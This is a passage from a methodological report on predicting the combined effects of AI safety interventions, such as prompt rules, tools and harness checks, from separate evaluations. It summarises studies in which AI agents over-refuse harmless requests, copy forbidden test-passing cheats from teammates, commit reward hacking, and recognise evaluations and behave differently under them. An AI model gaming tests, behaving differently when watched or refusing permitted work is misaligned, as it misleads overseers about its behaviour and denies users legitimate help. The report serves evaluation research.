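The comparison did not assume that the drugs' effects add up, because the later trial compared two drugs with the same two plus a third. AI developers could use the same design. If one team tests the rule against no changes, and the second team tests the harness check on an agent that already has the rule, their results can be combined to predict the effect of both changes together. This forecast assumes only that results carry over between settings, which the teams can check by comparing how the agent with only the rule behaves in each test.

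### Do rates carry over, or only effects?

Zivich and colleagues assumed that, among similar patients, the risk under each treatment was the same in both trials. A weaker assumption is that only the difference in risk between treatments was the same. *Constructing external comparator groups via transportability in mean or in effect measure* (Ung, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Under the stronger assumption, the analyst needs data on only the two treatments of interest, while the weaker one also requires data on a treatment that both studies included.

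Suppose two teams have tested the office agent as a chain, and these are their harm rates after reweighting to the second team's task mix:

| | No changes | Rule only | Rule and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team | 14% | 6% | – |
| Second team | ? | 10% | 8% |

The first team measured a harm rate of 14% with no changes and 6% with the rule. The second team measured 10% with the rule and 8% with both changes, but did not measure the rate with no changes. Estimating that missing rate requires an assumption about what carries over from the first team's setting. If rates carry over, the missing rate is 14%, and the two changes together cut harm by 6 points. If differences carry over, the rule cuts harm by 8 points in both settings, so the missing rate is 18% and the combined cut is 10 points. If ratios carry over, the rule multiplies harm by 6/14 in both settings, so the missing rate is 23.3%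 and the combined cut is about 15 points.

If the mismatch between 6% and 10% for the agent with only the rule is too large to be noise, it counts against the first answer but not the other two, which allow the settings to differ in their overall level of harm. Ung and colleagues confirm that the analysis based on differences doesn't require the shared groups to match. But under this weaker assumption, the test Zivich and colleagues used no longer applies, and the evaluator must choose a scale, as she does when she defines an interaction.

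Shook-Sa, Zivich and colleagues (2024) compared bridging with and without a shared group, using data from ACTG 320 and another HIV trial. They concluded that bridging without one needs weaker assumptions and gives more precise estimates. This doesn't contradict Ung and colleagues, because the analyst still needs the shared group if only effects carry over. If rates carry over, using the shared group in the estimate means assuming that its rate carries over too, so the group is more useful as a check.

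### Adjusted results in AI evaluation

Even in medicine, methods for extending trial results to other populations are not yet routine. Colnet and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found them still at the prototype stage, with no real use in clinical or public health decisions. One application in AI evaluation is *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025), which aims to estimate how the people affected by a deployed system would rate it when the available ratings come from other people judging other conversations. Some raters also drop out, perhaps because the content is unpleasant.

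Their method adds ratings from a language model prompted to answer as a person with particular characteristics. A statistical model, trained on the human ratings with the language model's ratings as one input, predicts how people would rate the deployment conversations. The method then subtracts the model's predictions from the available human ratings, weights these errors to match deployment, and adds their average to the average prediction for deployment. If the deployment predictions average 70 out of 100 and the human ratings are, on weighted average, 4 points below the predictions for them, the estimate is 66. Like the doubly robust estimator for joint effects, this method can tolerate errors in either the predictions or the weights if the other is accurate enough.

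Guerdan and colleagues tested the method by creating mismatches of different sizes in existing datasets. One test used conversations from a dataset called PRISM, with GPT-5 generating the ratings that stood in for human ones. Another used conversations and real human ratings from a dataset called DICES. The table shows the average error and how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value:

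| Method | PRISM error (scale 1–100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale 1–4) | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the available ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Reweight them only | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Use the simulated raters only | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| RePPI, an earlier way to combine the two | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| New doubly robust method | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

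Reweighting alone was worse than no adjustment on both datasets. The weights are simple proportions when there are two types of task, but for conversations an analyst has to estimate how much more common each kind of text is in deployment, and small errors in that estimate can produce extreme weights. The new method estimates each weight directly instead of dividing one estimated probability by another, as the usual approach does. On DICES, switching to the usual approach while keeping the rest of the doubly robust method reduced coverage from 86% to 32%.

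The method assumes *no concept drift*, which means that people with the same recorded characteristics would give the same content the same ratings in both settings. In a selection diagram, this means that no selection node points to the rating. The experiments did not test what happens when this assumption is false, and they concern the quality of one system, not the effect of changing it. An evaluator could estimate an intervention's effect by applying the method to results with and without it and subtracting, but to predict the effect of a combination she would still need joint runs or an assumption about how the interventions interact.

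Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, study programs that learn by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. Their program uses results from other settings to calculate either a value or a range for each action's reward in the new setting, which it uses to help choose which actions to try. They prove that the program's average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero as it makes more attempts.

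A simplified version of their example shows why a program should keep testing. Suppose people with some unrecorded trait do well only if untreated, and everyone else does well only if treated. If 40% of people in the first city have the trait, treating everyone succeeds for 60% of them and treating no one succeeds for 40%. If 70% have it in the second city, those rates are 30% and 70%, so treatment is the better choice in the first city but the worse one in the second.

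## What goes wrong when prompts, tools or deployment context differ?

Reweighting corrects a result for a different mix of tasks, but it assumes that the rest of the test stays the same in the target setting, including the prompt text, the agent's available actions, the model's response to the intervention and how the grader scores that response. These assumptions often fail in AI evaluations. Forecasts for combined interventions are especially vulnerable to this problem because an error in any of the separate results carries into the forecast.

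### The same intervention

A test of one safety prompt predicts what another will do elsewhere only if the two have the same effect, and "safety prompt" can refer to many different texts. The one in ClawsBench is ten detailed rules for office work, while the one in *Mind the GAP* (2026) is three sentences telling an agent to check that each tool call is authorized and to explain itself when it can't comply.

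Even prompts with the same meaning can have different effects. *Read and Ignore* (2026) describes experiments on agents that received no specific task. A Qwen model probed the limits of its environment in about three turns per run with the original prompts, but almost never with reworded ones. In an education scenario, the same model said that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 0% and 100%.

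The wording of users' requests matters too. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in a standard English wording and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. The average rate of unsafe answers usually changed little. Only 6 of 20 comparisons with the standard wording showed a statistically significant change, and 5 of those changes were decreases.

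Results for individual requests were much less stable. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording but an unsafe one in at least one other wording. When the researchers repeated the standard wording five times on two of the models, no request that had received a safe answer then received an unsafe one, so random variation doesn't explain the result. The models were from the GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 generation, and newer ones may be more or less sensitive to wording.

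An average can stay about the same under a new wording even when the results for particular requests change. This is a problem for any forecast that matches two safeguards' misses case by case, because rewording the requests may change which cases each safeguard misses. An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by testing the exact prompt that will be deployed, and can estimate the rest by trying several wordings of the requests.

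### Actions that the test makes impossible

A test can show how often an agent misuses an ability only if the agent has that ability during the test. Statisticians call this requirement *overlap*. If the refund company tests its confirmation rule on an agent without the refund tool, it won't learn whether the agent asks for confirmation before issuing a refund, however many trials it runs.

The plain office agents in ClawsBench show how misleading such a test can be. In OpenClaw, all six models took unsafe actions in at most 4% of the safety trials, but they safely completed at most 2% of them. Li and colleagues report both rates to separate agents that are "safe because careful" from those that are "safe because unable". Without the service files and prompt rules, GPT-5.4 took no unsafe actions in OpenClaw but took them in 10% of trials in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, probably because Codex's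 built-in tool definitions helped it to act at all. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was also higher in Codex, at 30% compared with 1% in OpenClaw.

One way to set aside the idle trials is to look only at those that ended in either an unsafe action or a safe completion. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in OpenClaw:

| | Unsafe action | Safely completed | Unsafe share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0% | 0% | undefined |
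| Prompt rules only | 17% | 15% | 53% |
| Service files only | 18% | 8% | 69% |
| Both | 23% | 26% | 47% |

The first row has no value in the last column, so we can't tell whether the rules made the plain agent more or less careful. For the agent that already had the files, adding the rules raised the rate of unsafe actions from 18% to 23%. The unsafe share fell from 69% to 47% because the agent finished many more tasks safely. These shares are only descriptive, since the rules may also have changed which tasks the agent got far enough to attempt.

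Some failures require both knowledge and access. On one task, Flash-Lite, running in Gemini CLI with the service files, used a single command to share confidential contracts in all ten runs. An agent that doesn't know the command can't make that mistake. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read a note saying that nobody should amend certain contracts until the client had been notified. The prompt rules told it to ignore instructions planted in documents, so it mistook the note for a planted instruction and changed all five contracts. Testing the rule on an agent that couldn't edit contracts would have missed this failure.

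*Mind the GAP* found that safety in a model's text answers does not transfer to its tool calls, so an evaluator who adds a tool needs to test safety again even if the prompt and model stay the same.

### The same response to the intervention

Using an effect measured in one setting to predict behavior in another also assumes that the system responds to the intervention the same way in both. With the service files, Flash-Lite's rate of unsafe actions was 18% in OpenClaw (95% confidence interval 11–27%) and 48% in Gemini CLI (34–63%). The intervals don't overlap, so the gap between harnesses is too large to be explained by chance.

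Li and colleagues attribute the gap to Gemini CLI's safety checker, which permits actions when it fails. OpenClaw instead blocks every command that isn't on a short list of permitted ones, and approved exceptions expire after 30 minutes. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by changing only the checker.

The prompt rules also had different effects in the two harnesses. When the researchers added them to the agent with the service files, the rate of unsafe actions rose by 5 percentage points in OpenClaw and fell by 15 in Gemini CLI. An evaluator who assumed the OpenClaw effect would carry over to Gemini CLI would have forecast a rate of 53% there, but the measured rate was 33%. The increase in OpenClaw could be noise, but even a forecast of no effect would have been 15 points too high for Gemini CLI. The rules may have helped more in Gemini CLI because Li and colleagues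 wrote them to correct mistakes that Flash-Lite had made there.

When agents had both additions, their success rates were much closer across harnesses, but the gains from the additions still differed. The additions raised GPT-5.4's success rate by 52 points in OpenClaw and 29 in Codex, because it started at 1% in OpenClaw and 30% in Codex. Its behavior also differed in ways that a difference in average ability would not explain. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 39 OpenClaw runs after seeing a warning that authentication was disabled, but it continued after seeing the identical warning in Codex.

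Changing the model can matter even more. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same four prompts, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. People who didn't know which prompt had produced a transcript scored that help from 0 to 2. That prompt raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with each of the four prompts. The study had only 15 transcripts for each model and prompt, 180 in total, but the difference is too large to be sampling noise. GPT-4o is also a much older model than Opus 4.7.

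Vishwarupe and colleagues write deployed behavior as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model, S the software and prompts around it, and C the context of use. A test of M alone doesn't determine B unless S and C are fixed or irrelevant. Their prompt experiment suggests that the effect of changing S also depends on M.

Harmful effects also vary between models. In *History Anchors* (2026), models saw a history of unsafe decisions and chose what to do next. Adding one sentence that asked them to stay consistent with that history raised the rate of unsafe choices by 98 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 91 for Opus 4.7, but only 14 for Haiku 4.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview already made unsafe choices 76% of the time without the sentence, so its rate couldn't rise by more than 24 points. The effect of safety warnings also varies. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), they reduced unsafe actions for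 most models, but by amounts that depended on the model and the type of risk.

Some of this variation may come from differences in how the systems behave without the prompt, even when the prompt does the same thing inside each one. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) finds that safety prompts mainly make a model more likely to refuse requests, whether harmful or harmless, and do less to improve its ability to tell the two apart.

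To see why this matters, suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 2 for harmful ones. A safety prompt lowers the threshold by 0.5:

| Starting threshold | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% → 6.7% | 15.9% → 30.9% |
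| 0 | 2.3% → 0.6% | 50.0% → 69.1% |

The prompt cuts harmful answers by 9 percentage points in the first system and less than 2 in the second, although it moves the threshold by the same amount in both. If an evaluator has reason to believe that this shift is stable, she can apply it, instead of the percentage-point effect, to the target system's starting rates. She should also measure refusals of harmless requests, because a lower threshold increases them.

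### The same measurement

Scores from two settings are comparable only if the same behavior gets the same score in both. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes an experiment with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which a grading fault violated this condition.

τ-bench grades a conversation by comparing the database the agent left with the one a correct solution would produce. The grading function builds the second database by resetting the system and running the correct solution, but it never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect τ-bench's own software, which uses the verdict from the first call and doesn't read the database again. Chen's harness graded each conversation separately after it had ended. By then the database already contained the correct solution, so the grader was comparing that solution with itself.

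Chen replayed the recorded tool calls of all 4,320 conversations on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered the four agents' scores by 24 to 34 points and changed their order. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place, with 98.0%, to third, about 9 points behind the new leader, Qwen3.7-Plus. This gap was larger than the margin of error, although DeepSeek's original lead was within it.

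Grading errors cancel in a comparison of two conditions if they add the same amount to both scores. But if the grader mistakenly passes a share q of failures in each condition, it records a true success rate of p as p + q(1 − p). Every difference between conditions is then multiplied by 1 − q, and so is every interaction on the percentage-point scale. In Chen's data q was about 83% overall, so a true improvement of 10 points would have looked like less than 2. A single correction factor wouldn't have fixed the comparison, because q ranged from about 70% for one agent to 94% for another.

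The text and the simulated users in a test are also part of the measurement. Chen translated τ-bench's policy, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese, separately and together. One agent sometimes stalled, which Chen defined as sending at least five almost empty replies in a row without calling a tool. Its results on retail tasks were:

| Text in Chinese | Conversations that stalled | Change in success rate |
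|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | – |
| Policy only | 2.6% | +5.1 points |
| Tool descriptions only | 0.6% | +9.6 points |
| Error messages only | 4.5% | +5.2 points |
| All three | 1.8% | +5.6 points |

Adding the three separate gains predicts an improvement of 19.9 points, more than three times the measured improvement. The baseline and the fully translated version ran at a different time from the other three, so a change in the underlying model could explain part of the discrepancy, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

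When the simulated users wrote in Chinese instead of English, the agent stalled more often on retail tasks (13.2% against 6.5%) but less often on airline tasks (4.3% against 9.7%). A developer who tested the change only on retail tasks would have wrongly predicted more stalling on airline tasks.

Chen recommends two easy checks for grading faults: grading a finished conversation twice to confirm that the verdict stays the same, and confirming that the database still holds what the agent left there. Either would have caught this fault. A third check, which Chen also used to audit the grader, is to submit a conversation in which the agent does nothing and confirm that it fails.

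### No influence between agents

Most evaluations assume that one agent's condition and behavior don't affect another agent's results. This assumption can fail when agents share files or read each other's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and passing it required a trick that the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated this way. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

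The size of the effect depended on the model. One accepted cheat raised the rate by 77 percentage points for GPT-4.1 (to 86%), 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna (to 96%) and 41 for GPT-5.6 Terra (to 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ordering may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

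A small effect on single agents can become a large one in a team. Suppose a new prompt rule cuts how often an agent cheats when working alone from 7% to 3.5%. In a team of 16 independent agents, the chance that at least one cheats in the first round falls from 69% to 43%. If the record then shows that cheat as accepted, and agents copy at the rates Vaid measured, about 66% of agents cheat in the second round without the rule and 43% with it. The rule's effect grows from 3.5 percentage points to 23. This calculation assumes that the rule doesn't change how readily agents copy, an assumption that can't be checked by testing single agents.

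Vaid's single agents and teams differed in their instructions as well as in the shared record. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. An evaluator who compared the original single-agent and team results would have attributed some of this sentence's effect to teamwork.

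Safeguards also interacted with what agents could see. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was marked as accepted. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. The reviewer judged code accurately, but testing its accuracy wouldn't have shown how well it could stop cheating from spreading.

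Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbors. With one planted cheater and no labels, the cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, and 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the experiments don't show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use.

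When agents can influence each other, an evaluator should assign each team as a whole to one condition. If only half of a team has a new rule, the rule can affect both halves through their shared record, and comparing the halves will then give a wrong estimate of its effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the same advice for experiments on people who use AI.

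### Models that recognize tests

A model's test results may not carry over to deployment if it can tell testing from deployment and behaves differently in each. There is now strong evidence that models can tell them apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rank the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best.

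This experiment asked models directly, so it measures whether they can recognize a test, not how often they consider the question unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite two reports of models doing so. Apollo Research found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming, and Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also notice a test without remarking on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that the internal activations of six open-weight models distinguish evaluation prompts from deployment prompts.

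*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal signals of being in a test. This altered safety-related behavior, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. A model might behave better because it treats its behavior as likely to be checked, or worse because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

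*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, gives an example of the first pattern. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Recognizing the test may not explain the gap, because the more obviously artificial tasks might also have been easier to handle safely. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it carried out the dangerous instruction.

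If recognition does change behavior, it can distort the effect of an intervention as well as the overall rate of harm. Suppose a prompt rule has these effects (the numbers are invented):

| | Harm without the rule | Harm with the rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suspects a test | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Model doesn't suspect a test | 12% | 5% | 7 points |
| Evaluation, suspicion in 80% of runs | 5.6% | 3.4% | 2.2 points |
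| Deployment, suspicion in 5% of runs | 11.6% | 4.9% | 6.7 points |

The evaluation understates the rule's benefit by two thirds, because a model that suspects it is being tested already behaves carefully without the rule. An evaluator could reweight the results if she knew when the model suspected a test, but its output may not reveal this. Adding a second intervention can also change how often the model suspects a test. For example, if an artificial-looking tool reveals the test, the tool and the rule will appear to interact in the evaluation even if their effects are additive in real use.

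One remedy is to make the test resemble deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. Signs that the model recognized a test matched those in real traffic much more closely in this simulation than in traditional evaluations. For types of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. A traditional evaluation built from prompts that had caused trouble before covered only some of these types, all of them disallowed content. On those types, it predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulation.

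The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies after release instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

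Developers can also compare the rate at which a model mentions being tested in evaluations with the rate in deployment, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does. A higher rate in evaluations is a warning, but similar rates don't rule out that the model recognizes tests without saying so.

### A stable system and stable users

Anyone who combines separate results also assumes that the system and its users stay the same from the first test to deployment. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run *human uplift studies*, which measure how much access to AI improves people's performance. One described a model that began refusing requests it had previously accepted, although its name hadn't changed. The researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

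A model update during a study can distort comparisons within it if some participants use the old version and others the new one. If the update reaches all participants in the same way, a comparison can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing system.

Users also change as they gain experience. One interviewee expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another pointed out that participants who aren't supposed to use AI can easily do so anyway, unlike patients in a drug trial who have no access to the drug, and this makes AI look less useful than it is. These accounts come from experienced researchers, but they don't measure how large the problems are, and only one interviewee worked at an AI company.

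In data from ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more over the life of one model than between that model and its successor. They caution that system prompt updates contributed to this variation, but such updates are also part of what an evaluator has to predict.

Rerunning the baseline with each test prevents some errors. Suppose that in March an agent does harm in 10% of conversations without a prompt rule and 6% with it. By June, a model update has lowered the baseline to 7%, and adding a tool raises the rate to 12%. An evaluator who uses the June baseline for both effects forecasts 6 + 12 − 7 = 11% for the combination. If she instead compares each result with the baseline from its own month, the effects are −4 and +5 points, and she forecasts 7 − 4 + 5 = 8% for June. The second forecast still assumes that the rule lowers the rate as much on the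 updated model as on the old one.

To deal with model changes, the interviewees mainly suggested access to fixed versions for the length of a study. For changes among users, they suggested measuring participants' skill with AI and accounting for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

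### Assumptions to check before combining results

| Assumption | Typical breach | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention is the same | The team rewrites the safety prompt before release | Test the exact text that will ship, and try several wordings of the requests |
| The test allows every relevant action | The agent lacks a tool that it will have in deployment | Report safe completions alongside unsafe actions, and rerun safety tests after adding a tool |
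| The system responds in the same way | A different model or harness changes the intervention's effect | Test each intervention alone in the target system |
| The same behavior gets the same score | The grader reads the wrong state, or the language of the test changes | Grade finished runs twice, and submit a run that should fail |
| Agents don't influence each other | Agents read their teammates' work | Assign whole teams to each condition |
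| The model behaves the same in tests and deployment | The model recognizes the evaluation | Use real conversations and realistic tools, then compare the forecast with behavior after release |
| The system and its users are stable | The model changes, or users become more skilled | Fix the model version, rerun the baseline with each test and record users' experience |

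## What can be said when the combined effect cannot be determined?

If no causal graph or assumption about the effects is strong enough to give a single forecast, an evaluator can still work out which values of the combined result are possible. The lowest and highest of these values are the *bounds* on the result. Each added assumption narrows the bounds, so she can see how much of a forecast comes from the data and how much from her assumptions.

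### Limits on the missing cell

Suppose the refund company measures how often its agent resolves a customer's request. The agent resolves 40% of requests as it stands, 55% with a new page of instructions, and 50% with a tool for searching company policies. (These numbers are invented.) The possible rates with both additions are:

| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
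| Neither addition ever makes the agent fail a request it would otherwise resolve | 55% | 100% |
| In addition, no request needs both | 55% | 65% |

The assumption in the second row leaves six kinds of request: those the agent always resolves, those it never resolves, those that only the instructions fix, those that only search fixes, those that either one fixes, and those that need both. The 55% measured with the instructions already includes every request that the agent resolves without help, with the instructions, or with either addition. The combined rate is therefore

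55% + (requests that only search fixes) + (requests that need both).

Search alone added 10 points, so the first bracket is between 0 and 10. The second is limited only by the number of remaining failures. If the evaluator assumes that the second is zero, the effects are at most additive, and the upper limit is 40 + 15 + 10 = 65.

If both tests used the same requests and the agent's results are repeatable, the evaluator can count the requests that only search fixes. Suppose these make up 6% of requests. The range in the second row then becomes 61% to 100%, and the figure in the third row is exactly 61%.

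The experiments on Lean tools and office agents include eight pairs of additions that can be used to check these limits. For five pairs, the measured success rate with both additions was between the better single result and the sum. For the other three, it was 2 to 4 points below the better single result, which sampling error could explain. It never exceeded the sum, but for the stronger office agents it could not have done so, because the sum was above 100%.

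The limits were less reliable for unsafe actions. In four of the five pairings of model and harness, the office agents' rate of unsafe actions with both additions was lower than the worse of the two rates with one addition. That would be impossible if neither addition ever prevented an unsafe action, which an evaluator might have assumed because each alone made the agents less safe. The direction of an addition's effect when tested alone is therefore weak evidence for its direction in the combination.

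### How large an interaction would change the decision?

An evaluator can do a *sensitivity analysis* instead of choosing an assumption. She works out how wrong a forecast would have to be to change her decision. In the example, adding the effects gives 65%, so the true combined rate is 65% plus the interaction. The company could get 55% by shipping the instructions alone, so shipping search as well is worthwhile only if the interaction is above −10 points.

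In general, the break-even interaction is the second addition's separate effect with the sign reversed, but the cost of the addition changes this value. If search is expensive enough that the company wants it to add at least 4 points, the break-even rises from −10 to −6.

A margin of −10 is not very comfortable, because several interactions among the Lean tools and the office agents were at least that large. Those additions had larger separate effects, though, which leaves more room for overlap. If neither addition can hurt, the interaction in the example can't fall below −10, and search could be useless but not harmful.

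The break-even value is an estimate. With 220 conversations in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for search's separate effect runs from about 1 to 19 points, so an interaction of −2 might be enough to cancel it.

### What free runs add

Without further assumptions, controlled one-at-a-time tests leave the bounds at 0% and 100%. The bounds are narrower when a test sets one factor and leaves the other free to vary. Suppose the company tests its confirmation rule and lets the agent decide whether to call the refund tool. The agent calls it in 60% of runs, and 3% of all runs contain both a call and harm.

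Suppose the harness forces a call every time. This changes nothing in the 60% of runs that had a call anyway, but nobody knows what would happen in the other 40%. The harm rate with the rule on and the call forced is therefore between 3%, if none of those other runs would cause harm, and 43%, if all of them would. James Robins and Charles Manski derived ranges of this kind around 1990.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the same reasoning to records of an AI system's past decisions and their results, to predict what the system will decide when someone changes its environment in a way that no test covered.

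They assume that the agent acts as if it had a *world model*, a structural causal model of its environment, and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. Utility is a score from 0 to 1 that the observer can also see. The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there. The observer doesn't know the agent's model, so she has to consider every model that fits the records.

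An agent is *weakly predictable* after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative has higher expected utility in every model that fits. It is *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all decisions but one. Weak predictability can be enough for safety if the decision she rules out is the dangerous one.

### When can an observer rule out a decision?

Suppose the change sets a variable Z to the value z. For each decision d, let s(d) be the share of recorded runs in which Z already had that value and the outcome was good, and let m(d) be the share in which Z had some other value. As with the forced tool call, the success rate of d after the change is at least s(d) and at most s(d) + m(d). The observer can rule out a decision d* if some other decision d does better even in the least favorable case:

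s(d) > s(d*) + m(d*)

This is Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues for a yes-or-no outcome when the agent has no further information about the case. If the agent also sees a context, such as the patient's age, let s(d) count only runs with that context, and let n(d) be the share of runs with both the context and Z = z. The condition becomes

s(d) / (n(d) + m(d)) > (s(d*) + m(d*)) / (n(d*) + m(d*))

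The theorem holds in both directions. If the condition fails for every pair of decisions, there are two world models that fit the records but lead to different choices.

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure Z also affects the outcome, and there are five equally common types of patient. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment works in the current population. Doctors now want to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. In the table, each pair of numbers gives the outcome under treatment 0 and then under treatment 1, where 1 is good:

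| Patient type | Natural Z | Recorded outcomes | With Z fixed at 1, first model | With Z fixed at 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Success rate** | | **40%, 60%** | **20%, 80%** | **80%, 40%** |

Both models fit the records perfectly. They match on types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at the target value, and differ on the rest. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0.

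The *preference gap* is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's model. For treatment 1 over treatment 0, its lowest possible value is s(1) − s(0) − m(0) = 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. For treatment 0 over treatment 1, it is 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.8. An observer could rule out a treatment only if one of these lowest values were positive, so she can't rule out either. The records still give her some information, because both values would be −1 without them.

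Different outcomes would not have helped, because the condition can hold only if the shares of runs with Z = z under the two decisions add up to more than 100%. Here each share is 40%, so they add up to 80%. When the decision doesn't affect Z, the two shares are equal, so the observer can rule anything out only if Z = z in more than half of the recorded runs.

### Using separate tests to limit a combination

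Theorem 2 is the closest formal result to predicting the effect of combined interventions from separate ones. The agent is grounded in several environments, each with some variables set, and an observer wants to predict the agent's choice when a larger set of variables is set at once. She calculates the limits from Theorem 1 in each environment, treating the variables still free there as Z. For each decision, she keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit across the environments.

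Suppose the refund agent can either issue a refund or hand the customer to a person. One test made every customer confirm the request but left it to the agent whether to open the account record. Another kept the record open but left confirmation to the customer. In deployment the harness will enforce both. With invented numbers, the limits on the success rate are:

| | Refund | Hand over |
|---|---|---|
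| Confirmation enforced | 60–70% | 20–70% |
| Record kept open | 35–85% | 45–55% |
| Both tests together | **60–70%** | **45–55%** |

Neither test alone rules out a decision, because the ranges overlap in each of the first two rows. Together, the tests show that refunding succeeds at least 60% of the time and handing over succeeds at most 55% of the time, so an agent that fits the assumptions will not hand over. No test enforced both conditions at once, and the calculation requires no assumption about how they interact.

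Adding an environment never loosens the limits, because the observer keeps only the tightest ones. Bellot and colleagues prove that an environment with some of the variables set is at least as informative as one with none set. Such an environment helps most when the variables left free often take their target values anyway. In the example, the first test gives a narrow range for refunds because the agent usually opened the record before refunding. Bellot and colleagues state the theorem for any number of environments, but their proof that no tighter limits exist covers only two environments that together set every variable in the combination.

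Strict one-at-a-time tests give the least information about the combination. If the record is always closed in the confirmation test, s is 0 and m is 1 for both decisions. The lower limit on the preference gap is then −1, so the test gives no information about the combination. For the controlled evaluations usual in AI, Theorem 2 only confirms that the missing cell is undetermined. The theorem becomes useful when a tool is available but optional, or when some users have already adopted the other change.

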